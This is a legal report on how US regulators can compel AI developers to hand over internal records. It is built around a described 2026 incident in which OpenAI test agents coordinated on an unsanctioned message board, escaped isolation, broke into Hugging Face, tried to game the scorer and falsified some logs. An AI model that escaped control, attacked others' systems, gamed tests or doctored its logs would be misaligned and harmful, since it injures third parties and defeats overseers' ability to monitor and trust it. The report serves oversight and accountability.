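# Regulators' Statutory Powers to Obtain AI Developers' Internal Records

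## What regulators' access powers are and which AI company records they concern

An access power is a legal power to make a firm hand over, show or explain its records, its systems or what its staff know. Bank supervisors, medicines agencies and nuclear inspectorates have long held such powers because much of what they oversee happens inside companies and leaves few traces outside. A regulator can use an access power before any lawsuit exists, and in some sectors without suspecting wrongdoing, whereas an ordinary litigant usually has to sue before requesting evidence through discovery, the court-supervised exchange of evidence between the parties.

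Legislatures now have to decide how far such powers should extend over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies test their models, use them internally and decide on releases mostly in private. Outside evaluators have usually tested models through external interfaces before release, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out, but the risks also depend on how developers use and govern the models internally.

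### Four kinds of power

The simplest kind of access power is the one-off demand, in which an agency writes to a firm, describes the documents or answers it wants and sets a deadline. It works best when the official already knows roughly what to look for. American agencies use administrative subpoenas or civil investigative demands. An official can issue an administrative subpoena without a judge, and enforces it through a court if the firm resists. A civil investigative demand is a statutory form of subpoena that can also require written answers and reports. The European Commission uses requests for information. In 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which relays a Euronews report.

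A standing right to examine lets officials visit a firm, read its files, question its staff and return, all without alleging a violation. Charnock and colleagues cite American statutes that provide for on-site review in banking and meat production, and a federal regulation that does so for nuclear power. Lawyers call it supervision when officials combine regular access with discretion over what to ask a firm to change. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* recommends this model for AI.

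Duties to keep or file records apply before any official requests the records. A legislature can require a firm to create a log, store it for a set number of years, or send a report to an agency within days of an accident. The Decoder reported that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wants developers to log misbehaviour by their AI agents systematically. METR cannot legally require them to do so.

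Extended time to sue is grouped with the access powers, though it is not strictly one of them, because records surface late. A claim must be brought within its limitation period, so if a memo proving a violation turns up after that period ends, it is too late to sue. Legislatures have sometimes lengthened the period or started it when the violation is discovered.

Each of these powers is weak alone. If a developer deletes its agent logs after thirty days, officials who subpoena them on the fortieth day will get nothing, however severe the penalty for refusal. If the developer keeps the logs for years but officials have no right to inspect its records, they have to guess that the logs exist before they can ask for them.

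### Four questions to ask of any power

Powers with the same name can differ a good deal in strength, depending on what triggers them and what they cover. An official may need a suspected violation or a reported incident to use a power, or may need neither. The power may cover only existing documents, or it may also cover written answers that the firm must compose, interviews, computer systems, and files that a cloud provider or foreign affiliate holds.

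Some agencies can directly fine a firm that refuses to hand over records. Others must first get a court order, and the firm risks a penalty only if it defies that order. A fine far below the value of keeping the records secret does little to deter refusal. Incomplete answers need a penalty too, because a company that can quietly omit records has little reason to refuse openly.

If only agency staff may read the files a firm hands over, the agency can require the firm to include trade secrets and security details that it would never publish, but the public then has to trust the agency's reading of them. If the agency can pass the files to prosecutors or other regulators, the firm has more to fear and will fight harder to limit what it must hand over.

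### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model with tools that let it run code or fetch files over many steps. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

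In its technical report, OpenAI traces the incident to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage late on July 4 and another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the compromised installation offline. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. By July 8, agents had found a new way onto the internet, and between July 11 and July 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 of its dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

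The public learned this in stages. Hugging Face, the victim, published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. It described an intrusion by autonomous agents and a log of more than 17,000 events, but the company did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, connected it with the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and published a first account on July 21. It published its technical report on August 26, the same day that outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators reported that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended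 to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

An official who wanted to check these accounts would need records that only the companies hold.

| Published claim | Who published it | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder left more than 17,000 recorded events | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's server logs, matched against OpenAI's agent transcripts |
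| On-call staff saw no need to stop the run on June 27 | OpenAI | The alert ticket, responders' notes and staff messages of that day |
| OpenAI found no evidence that any internal workload had fetched or run a software image that agents had tampered with | OpenAI | Download and execution logs for every workload that could have fetched it |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Wijk and colleagues | All ExploitGym transcripts from the period, including those that the investigators' search terms missed |
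| OpenAI did not intend to release the main model | OpenAI | Training plans, release decisions and board papers |

### What a developer's records can prove

Training and evaluation results show what a model could do and when the developer knew it. OpenAI has disclosed that it trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration among agents, but it cited intellectual property in redacting part of what Wijk and colleagues had written about the model's training and use. The training records might show whether OpenAI had rewarded anything like the July behaviour. Regulators also need to know how a test was set up to interpret its scores. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were mostly those with impossible tasks.

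An agent transcript is the step-by-step record of one run, and it may include the chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. Transcripts are the best evidence of what a system did, and the recorded reasoning can change the explanation of why it did it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* recounts that Hugging Face's investigators, who reconstructed the intruder's actions, believed it was after benchmark materials and reference solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had the chains of thought, concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

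Transcripts can be unreliable, though. In about 7% of those that Wijk and colleagues reviewed, agents had made the log show a different command from the one they ran. These cases were small and easy to spot. OpenAI also didn't copy the message board until July 20, after agents had gained rights that might have let them edit it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents edited it, but could not rule it out.

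Incident reports, and the alerts and tickets behind them, show the order of events and how many similar incidents occurred. Risk assessments can help show whether a company foresaw the danger. California's Attorney General, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, argues that the attack was foreseeable, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. OpenAI acknowledges that it designed its controls partly to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, so it had considered the danger in some form. An assessment from the spring would show how likely OpenAI thought an escape was, which could help either side.

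Records of release decisions show who approved a model, on what evidence and over whose objections. If a model is never released, the equivalent records are approvals for tests or for internal deployment, meaning the developer's own use of the model. Somebody at OpenAI approved the restart of experiments on July 7, two days after responders found an administrator-level compromise. The record of that approval would show what that person had read.

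Staff messages are often the only evidence of who knew what. OpenAI writes that on July 5 and 6 the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response. But it also says that an internal team had seen message-board activity around May 26, and that the June 27 responders had identified the board. Both statements can be true in a large company, and the messages and tickets would show how far staff had passed the information on.

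Board papers show what executives told the directors and what the directors asked. Even a regulator may be unable to obtain some of this material, because companies commonly claim privilege, the right to withhold certain communications with counsel, over work by experts retained to assist their lawyers. OpenAI describes CrowdStrike, the security firm that helped with its response, as one such expert.

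### Records about a model and access to the model

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things an outside assessor might get: documentation, such as test results, agent logs and incident reports; staff, through interviews or demonstrations; and infrastructure, which includes monitoring systems and the internal models themselves. The difference between documentation and infrastructure is easy to miss in a statute. An official can learn from records what happened and who knew, while access to the model lets her rerun the situation without the impossible tasks, or with different instructions, to see whether the agents still attack.

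Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the research model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers too. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the main model under other conditions. Querying the model, however, would not have shown why on-call staff let the June run continue. A power to demand "documents" may well not cover a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, and access to the weights would not give a regulator the company's memos.

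Regulators also need the means to read the records they obtain. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Those agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. In July, the safety filters of commercial models had blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack logs, so it used an openly available model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. A regulator that subpoenaed the same files would need comparable computing power, and perhaps a model without those filters.

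### Why public documents cannot settle such questions

OpenAI published a lot of unflattering information about itself, including the missed alerts, and Wijk and colleagues praise its staff for being forthcoming. But readers cannot tell whether a published account is complete, because they cannot see what it leaves out.

The four questions show how much the outside investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. It began with an agreement with OpenAI and covered the dates OpenAI set and seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. Its scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. OpenAI would have faced no penalty for refusing a request. Before the report was published, OpenAI used its right to redact non-public information, although the investigators state that, except where they note it, no redaction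 removed anything important to their conclusions. They also admit that they made some judgment calls in drafting partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their findings.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, it ran a broader search and shared 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators revised their report substantially as their access widened. The two reports of August 26 cannot be treated as checks on each other, because Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

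Outsiders cannot even be sure that the evidence survives. OpenAI writes that on July 5 it preserved the storage of the compromised Artifactory installation, but it told the investigators that switching to a fresh installation on July 6 had erased the messages on the earlier board. Both statements can be true if the preserved storage contains a copy of the old board, but readers of the two reports cannot tell whether it does. Fifteen state attorneys general had already told OpenAI to preserve all records of the breach, including an agent's notes to itself on escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*).

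Official inquiries continued after the reports were published. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and wrote that "the American people deserve to know the details of what went on", Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. California sued on November 16, alleging that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK. No court has tested the allegation, and the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The gap may partly reflect differences in what each side counts as a loss of control. To resolve it, a court would need OpenAI's internal list of incidents and the criteria staff used to add events to it.

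## Subpoenas and civil investigative demands

An American agency that wanted OpenAI's internal list of incidents could send the company a written demand and go to court only if it refused. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, has had this power since the 1930s. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has a broader version of this power and has used it on AI developers since 2023. State attorneys general now send their own demands.

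### From authorisation to contempt

SEC staff can ask a firm for documents at any time, but the firm may decline until the agency issues a formal order of investigation, which identifies the laws that someone may have broken and the staff who may issue subpoenas. From 2009 the commissioners let their director of enforcement issue these orders, but they took that authority back in March 2025. The FTC's equivalent is a resolution, and a commissioner must personally sign each demand made under it. One resolution can cover a subject for years, so staff who start investigating another company may need only a commissioner's signature.

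The SEC can subpoena witnesses and records. It can separately require sworn written statements, as it did in 2002 when it made the chief executives of hundreds of large companies vouch for their accounts. The FTC investigates unfair or deceptive practices with civil investigative demands, which journalists usually call subpoenas. In a single demand, it can ask for documents, physical objects, written answers, new reports and oral testimony. The recipient must certify under oath that it has produced all the documents the demand covers. An executive who signs a false certificate risks prosecution, which discourages quiet omissions.

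Congress defined "documentary material" in the FTC's statute to include logs, electronic files and other data stored in any medium. Model weights are data stored in a medium, so the FTC could argue that a suitably worded demand covers them. No court appears to have ruled on the argument.

After a demand is issued, the company and the agency negotiate its scope. Under FTC rules, the company's lawyers must meet the staff within 14 days, and the commissioners will normally ignore any objection the lawyers did not raise at that meeting. The two sides negotiate whose files the company will search, for which dates and with which search terms. These details can determine what an investigator learns. In the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's second, broader search yielded about four times as many agent transcripts as its first.

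If FTC staff won't narrow the demand enough, the company can petition the commission to limit or quash it. The petition is due within 20 days of service or by the compliance date, whichever comes first, though staff can extend the deadline in writing. Filing suspends the company's duty to comply with the parts it disputes. FTC rules give the commissioners 40 days to decide. One of them signed the demand, and they seldom set one aside. Petitions and rulings are also public, so filing may reveal an investigation that was not publicly known. The SEC has no such procedure, so a recipient that cannot persuade the staff must either comply or refuse and wait to see whether the SEC seeks a court order.

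Neither agency can punish a refusal itself. Each has to ask a federal district court to order compliance, and courts generally won't let a recipient sue first to block the demand. The judge usually decides on written arguments, without a trial. A company that defies the order is in contempt, and the judge can fine it every day until it complies, or jail the people responsible. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the defendant's resources when setting these fines, so they can be large enough to matter to a rich company. Anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, whether or not a court has ordered production.

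Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the agency compel companies to provide information for studies. Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026) explains that the FTC uses a civil investigative demand to find out whether particular conduct broke the law, and a 6(b) order to learn how a market works, publish findings and set priorities. A company that receives a 6(b) order must answer it, and a company official must swear to the report. If the company doesn't comply, the FTC can sue, and daily penalties can start after a 30-day grace period. Congress set the penalty at $100 a day, and inflation adjustments have raised it only to several hundred dollars. That is trivial for a company preparing a large share offering, so the pressure to comply comes mainly from the prospect of a court order.

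| | SEC subpoena | FTC civil investigative demand | FTC section 6(b) order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 15 U.S.C. 78u | 15 U.S.C. 57b-1 | 15 U.S.C. 46(b) |
| Subject | A possible past, present or imminent breach of securities law | A possible unfair or deceptive practice, or a competition violation | A company's organisation, business, conduct, practices or management |
| Authority inside the agency | Formal order | Resolution and a commissioner's signature | Resolution and a commissioner's signature |
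| Petition to the agency | None | Within 20 days, or by the compliance date if sooner | Within 20 days, or by the compliance date if sooner |
| Cost of refusal | Contempt after a court order; also a misdemeanour carrying up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine | Contempt after a court order | Daily penalty after notice and 30 days; contempt after a court order |

### Why agencies do not need probable cause

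Police who want to search an office normally need a warrant, and to get one they must show probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that they will find evidence of a crime. The Supreme Court declined to hold administrative demands to that standard in *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946). A federal official had subpoenaed newspaper publishers' records to learn whether the national wage law covered them and whether they had obeyed it. The publishers called this an unconstitutional search. The Court replied that nobody had entered their premises or seized anything, and that they could argue their case before a judge before they handed over a page. It was enough that Congress had authorised the investigation, that the records were relevant to it and that the demand was not too broad or too vague. (Courts apply different rules when officials want to enter a building.)

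The publishers had also argued that the official should first prove that the wage law applied to them. The Court disagreed, since that was part of what he was investigating. Courts would respond the same way to an AI developer that refused to produce records of internal tests because it believed consumer law did not apply. Unless the law clearly does not apply, courts usually let the agency collect the evidence first and decide coverage later.

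*United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), which concerned a section 6(b) order, went further. The FTC had won an order against salt producers for fixing prices, and it then required them to file reports showing how they were complying. Morton Salt and another producer refused. Justice Jackson compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on a suspicion that the law is being violated, or "just because it wants assurance that it is not." He wrote that even a demand prompted by "official curiosity" would be lawful if the agency had authority to inquire, the demand was definite enough and the information was reasonably relevant.

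The Supreme Court set out the modern test for enforcing a summons in *United States v. Powell* (1964). The tax authorities wanted to re-examine a laundry company's returns after the ordinary three-year limit had passed, which they could do only if there had been fraud. The company's president, Max Powell, demanded that they show grounds for suspecting fraud. The Court held that the authorities need only show that they had a legitimate purpose, that the records were relevant to it, that they did not already have the information, and that they had followed the required internal steps. It also held that a judge must not enforce a summons issued for an improper purpose, such as harassing the recipient or pressing it to settle another dispute.

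Lower courts have applied much the same test to other agencies. They also consider the burden of compliance, but in *FTC v. Texaco* (1977) the federal appeals court in Washington would not narrow subpoenas on that ground unless compliance threatened to unduly disrupt a business or seriously hinder its normal operations. A company with thousands of employees and AI tools for sorting documents will struggle to show that a long demand does this, although its AI agents may generate more transcripts than any earlier court has had to consider.

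A company that loses in the district court has little hope on appeal. In *McLane Co. v. EEOC* (2017), the federal employment discrimination agency was investigating a strength test that a grocery distributor gave to workers in physically demanding jobs. A woman had lost her job after failing the test on her return from maternity leave. The agency sought the names and contact details of others who had taken it, but the district judge refused to order the company to supply them. The appeals court reversed him without deferring to his decision. The Supreme Court held that appeals courts should defer to the district judge on whether to enforce a subpoena, and reverse only if the judge abused his discretion. This rule also makes a developer's victory in the district court harder to overturn. When McLane's case went back, however, the appeals court again sided with the agency, concluding that the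 judge had misunderstood what relevance required.

### A demand that failed

Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these demands. In August 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lending and other financial services for households, sent a civil investigative demand to the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools. The Council accredited for-profit colleges, whose students could then get federal loans. The CFPB asked the Council to identify the colleges it had accredited since 2010 and the people who had worked on certain accreditations.

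The CFPB's statute requires each demand to identify the conduct under investigation and the law it may violate. In a demand to the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools, the CFPB said it was investigating whether anyone had engaged in "unlawful acts and practices in connection with accrediting for-profit colleges". Its lawyers later said in court that it was really interested in the colleges' lending, which the demand did not mention. The Council replied that the CFPB has no authority over accreditation, and a district judge agreed.

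In April 2017 the appeals court in Washington upheld the judge's decision on a narrower ground. The court said a judge cannot decide whether records are relevant to an investigation if the agency won't describe the investigation. The CFPB's phrase could have covered almost any misconduct by anyone connected with accreditation, and the legal provisions the CFPB cited were too general to narrow it. The court left open whether the CFPB could have investigated the Council under a better description.

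The decision bears directly on the FTC because the FTC's statute contains nearly the same sentence. A demand that announced only an inquiry into unlawful practices "in connection with frontier AI" would invite the same objection. But an agency can name the suspected deception and the relevant law in two sentences, and courts have usually accepted broad FTC resolutions. The Council's resistance also delayed the inquiry, with 20 months passing between the demand and the appeal ruling. A developer could release several generations of models in that time, so even a weak objection may be worth making.

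### FTC demands from 2023 to 2025

The FTC's first known demand to a frontier developer went to OpenAI in 2023, and the *Washington Post* published the 20-page text that July. The agency was investigating whether OpenAI had used unfair or deceptive privacy and data security practices, or had harmed consumers, including by damaging their reputations. It asked how the company trained its models, assessed risk before releasing them, and handled complaints that ChatGPT had made false statements about real people. It also asked about a March 2023 bug that exposed some users' payment information. Two years later, the FTC had announced no case against OpenAI from the investigation. Agencies drop investigations for many reasons and seldom explain them, so the absence of a case does not show that the records were harmless.

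In November 2023 the Federal Trade Commission voted 3–0 to authorise compulsory process in investigations of products and services that use AI or claim to use it. The resolution lasts ten years. During that time, staff need only a commissioner's signature, not a new vote, to send an AI company a demand on a subject the resolution covers.

The FTC issued its first 6(b) orders on AI in January 2024. It did not need to suspect a violation. The orders gave Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI 45 days to respond and covered the cloud companies' investments in AI developers. The staff report of January 2025 described terms that outsiders had mostly only guessed at: rights to a share of revenue, some rights of control and consultation, and commitments by the developers to spend much of the money on their investors' computing services. The study did not address model safety, but it showed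 that the FTC could get confidential business terms from several rivals at once, compare them and publish its findings within about a year.

In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into the effects of chatbots on children and sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described the inquiry as a sign that federal enforcement was looming. The agency asked about safety work, including how the companies tested for harm to young users before and after release and how they made money from engagement. The orders covered nearly as much as a standing examination would, but each required only one report, so the FTC would need another order to learn what changed the following year.

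### The October 2026 demands

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that an FTC official confirmed on September 30, 2026, that the agency was investigating leading AI developers and METR. The investigation had begun before the July break-in at Hugging Face, whereas an agency that could act only on a reported incident would have had to wait for one.

The FTC sent the demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. Each is more than 50 pages long, according to a person familiar with them cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). They call for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*) but declined to comment further on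 the investigation. Infobae reports that OpenAI promised to cooperate constructively.

Twelve days later, the FTC sent demands for Anthropic executives to testify, a spokesperson told Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). People at other AI companies also received demands, but the spokesperson did not name them. The FTC has not disclosed which Anthropic executives it wants to testify or when. CBS News had written that the FTC could compel the companies to testify "before Congress", which seems to be a mistake. A civil investigative demand for testimony requires a witness to answer an FTC investigator's questions under oath, with a lawyer present and the public excluded.

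Testimony matters because some decisions regulators care about leave little documentation. A ticket may show that on-call staff let a run continue but not what they understood about it. An investigator can ask them that, and who else they told. She will ask better questions after reading the documents, so the order of the demands matters. Twelve days is very little time to produce and read what a 50-page demand covers, and the FTC may well have set the hearings for much later.

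Curi's source said the FTC would also send demands to third parties later. Infobae, citing Reuters, reports that the investigation includes METR because OpenAI and Anthropic had both used it to analyse incidents with their agents. No published report confirms that METR has received a demand. METR is a non-profit, and most of the FTC's consumer protection law applies to businesses run for profit, but the FTC can send a civil investigative demand to any person or organisation that may hold relevant information. METR could therefore be required to provide information even if the FTC could never bring a case against it.

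An evaluator that holds a developer's transcripts under a confidentiality agreement may have to give them to the government, and that prospect may lead the developer to share less with the next evaluator. But the FTC could compare an evaluator's notes with the developer's own account, and the notes might include passages that the developer removed from a published report. In *SEC v. Jerry T. O'Brien, Inc.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the SEC need not tell the target of an investigation when it subpoenas someone else.

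Anthropic may be able to argue that the FTC's document demands are politically motivated, and under *Powell* a judge who believed that the FTC was punishing a political opponent could refuse to enforce them. In its filing for a share offering, Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the administration's focus on the company appears to support this warning. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the administration's AI policy. Reuters reported that the White House gained more control over regulators after Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025 (*La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*, carried by Boursorama). But OpenAI also received document demands, and the demands followed serious incidents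 at both companies, so Anthropic would need stronger evidence of a political motive than the scrutiny itself.

The 20-day deadline for petitioning to quash the October 14 demands passed on November 3, unless FTC staff extended it. Press reports mention no petition by either company and no FTC request for a court order. In its report on the testimony demands, Infobae noted that the FTC had announced no formal action against either company. The companies may be producing documents, or they may have agreed with the staff to postpone everything.

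Regulators may also have issued demands that nobody has reported. Chris Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection work, told senators at his confirmation hearing that the agency takes Google's use of AI search features in schools very seriously, but he would not discuss non-public investigations, according to Boursorama. Google declined to comment.

### How widely the FTC defines a document

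The text of the October 14 demands is not public, but the 6(b) orders that the FTC issued on October 28 suggest how it now drafts such demands. The orders went to nine airlines, ride-sharing firms, delivery firms and retailers, and concern how the companies use personal data to set individual prices and pay. The National Law Review reports that the FTC's definition of "document" covers chats, texts and direct messages, employees' own devices, and content in shared workspaces. It expressly includes material in ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and Claude.

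If a pricing analyst asks Claude to explain why a discount failed, her employer may have to produce both the question and the answer. Employees often write more freely to a chatbot than to a colleague, and they may not think of the exchange as a company record. The National Law Review advises recipients of an order to preserve chatbot logs and ordinary chat messages as soon as it arrives.

The same definition would have a much greater effect on a frontier developer, where engineers use AI systems to write code, read alerts and draft incident reports. Their conversations with those systems could show what the engineers knew on a given day. If agents do the work, their transcripts may be the only record of why an agent made a change or closed an alert. The October 14 demands may not use this definition, and OpenAI and Anthropic could object to its breadth. But the companies would have trouble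 arguing that such records are too unusual to search, now that the FTC expects a supermarket or an airline to search them.

Almost all of the requests in the pricing orders go back to January 1, 2023, and requests about research projects go back two years further. Companies must talk to the staff within 14 days and answer within 45, which puts most of the deadlines in mid-December. Legal 500 notes that the questions cover internal communications and A/B tests, in which a company gives different customers different versions of a product and compares the results. A similar question to an AI developer might cover tests comparing a more cautious chatbot with a more engaging one.

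A wide definition does not help an agency that questions the wrong company. The FTC says its 2024 pricing study "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions", because it had questioned consultancies and other middlemen rather than the businesses that set prices. An inquiry into a model's safety could fail in the same way if the agency questioned only the companies that deploy the model or the outside evaluators who test it.

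### Demands from state attorneys general

A state attorney general can usually subpoena a company before suing it, under the state's consumer protection statute or a similar law. New York's attorney general, for example, can issue subpoenas while investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. A recipient that resists a subpoena has to argue in the courts of the state that issued it. Several states can also investigate at once and divide the work.

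On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of states, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). The subpoena covered advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, minors and older people, deep learning models and internal policies. OpenAI said it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and would respond "constructively", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). The ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* cites a *New York Times* report that New York and Colorado are among the states leading the investigation.

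The size of the coalition is less certain. Lyn (2026), in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*, takes the figure of 42 from the *Wall Street Journal*, which had seen the subpoena, but neither Reuters nor the Associated Press gives a number. Lyn also adds model sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them, to the list of subjects. To answer properly, OpenAI might have to produce training and evaluation records that show whether it knew about this tendency and what it gave up to reduce it. A consumer protection subpoena can therefore reach detailed records of a developer's technical work.

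Other states have acted alone. Lyn reports that California's attorney general announced an investigation in January 2026 into sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, and that Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation in April into ChatGPT's role in a shooting at Florida State University. Florida then became the first state to sue OpenAI. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings". Florida would struggle to prove this without the warnings, the names of the people who received them and some record of how they responded.

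Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, the day the FTC sent its demands. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separately in their own courts (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*), though some reports treat the cases as a single multistate suit. The states accuse OpenAI of hurting children and deceiving adults about ChatGPT's safety. OpenAI says it has built protections for young users and keeps improving them. New York and Colorado did not join, so the investigation behind the June subpoena is probably still going on.

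The complaints extend beyond what ChatGPT tells children. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the states also cite reported cybersecurity incidents among their concerns about how OpenAI manages risk. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they argue that the company has created a public nuisance, and they want the courts to restrict its development of self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. The request for this restriction would make OpenAI's research plans and alignment tests relevant evidence, which the states will now have to seek mainly through court-supervised discovery. OpenAI can first ask the judge to strike the request for the restriction.

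Fifteen attorneys general sent OpenAI a preservation letter after the Hugging Face break-in. Such a letter does not give a state the company's records, but if the company later deletes them, it will find the deletion much harder to explain.

### The need for a link to unfair or deceptive conduct

The FTC can send a civil investigative demand only when it is investigating a possible unfair or deceptive practice, or a competition violation. A model's potential danger is not enough by itself. Curi describes the October investigation as focused on potential consumer protection violations, which probably explains why the agency wants marketing materials and privacy policies together with safety records. With both, it can compare the incidents that occurred with what the company led its customers to expect.

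Under FTC policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. Suppose a developer advertises that it tests every model in an isolated environment, while its engineers keep reporting that models escape. Those reports are plainly relevant to whether the advertisement was true. If the developer had promised nothing about its tests, the FTC would have much less to compare the reports with. The deception theory therefore creates the most legal risk for companies that publish detailed safety commitments, and it gives other companies a reason to stay vague unless a separate law requires them to publish.

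Congress lets the FTC call a practice unfair even if the company broke no promise. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court accepted that a hotel group's poor computer security could meet this test after hackers stole guests' payment details. A developer whose AI agents broke into another company's systems and exposed customers' data could face a similar claim.

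Other safety records fit less well with the FTC's consumer-protection authority. A test might show that an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon, but nobody has bought the model, and the people at risk are the general public rather than the company's customers. An agent that escapes its test environment and is caught an hour later may also have injured no consumer. The FTC could reply that the company had assured customers it managed such risks, or that injury was likely if the company kept testing in the same way. Both arguments are plausible, but no court has ruled on either in a case about frontier AI.

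Infobae reports that Ferguson told Reuters in September that companies should answer for the harm their chatbots do, and that reviews of the logs had shown the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. That view makes a consumer protection case easier to bring, since it is simpler to hold a company responsible for what it told a system to do. The published evidence on the July break-in fits that view less well, because OpenAI had told the agents to exploit software but not to set up a message board or attack Hugging Face.

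Courts apply this limit loosely when the FTC seeks to enforce a demand. A judge asks only whether the records are reasonably relevant to a subject that the FTC may investigate, and under *Oklahoma Press* the agency need not prove its case first. A developer would probably do better to challenge particular requests, such as one for biological test results in an inquiry about misleading advertisements aimed at teenagers, than to claim that its safety work lies entirely outside consumer law.

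The FTC could also avoid much of this difficulty by using a 6(b) order, which would not require it to name a suspected violation. Congress allowed it to ask about a company's "organization, business, conduct, practices, management", which easily covers release decisions and internal testing. As far as is publicly known, the agency has never used section 6(b) to study how frontier developers test and control their most capable models. It would learn more about the industry from such a study than from a demand built around two companies' incidents, but it would still need an unfair or deceptive practice, or some other violation, before it could make any company change what it does.

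State attorneys general can sometimes rely on nuisance or criminal law, which is why Florida could investigate a shooting and eight states could ask a court about self-improving models. The SEC needs a link to investors. In February 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether the company's investors had been misled around the time of Sam Altman's brief removal as chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic have since filed to sell shares to the public. If either company plays down a serious incident in its prospectus, the SEC could demand the incident records to check the statement, even if the model involved never reached a customer.

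## Examinations and inspections that need no suspicion

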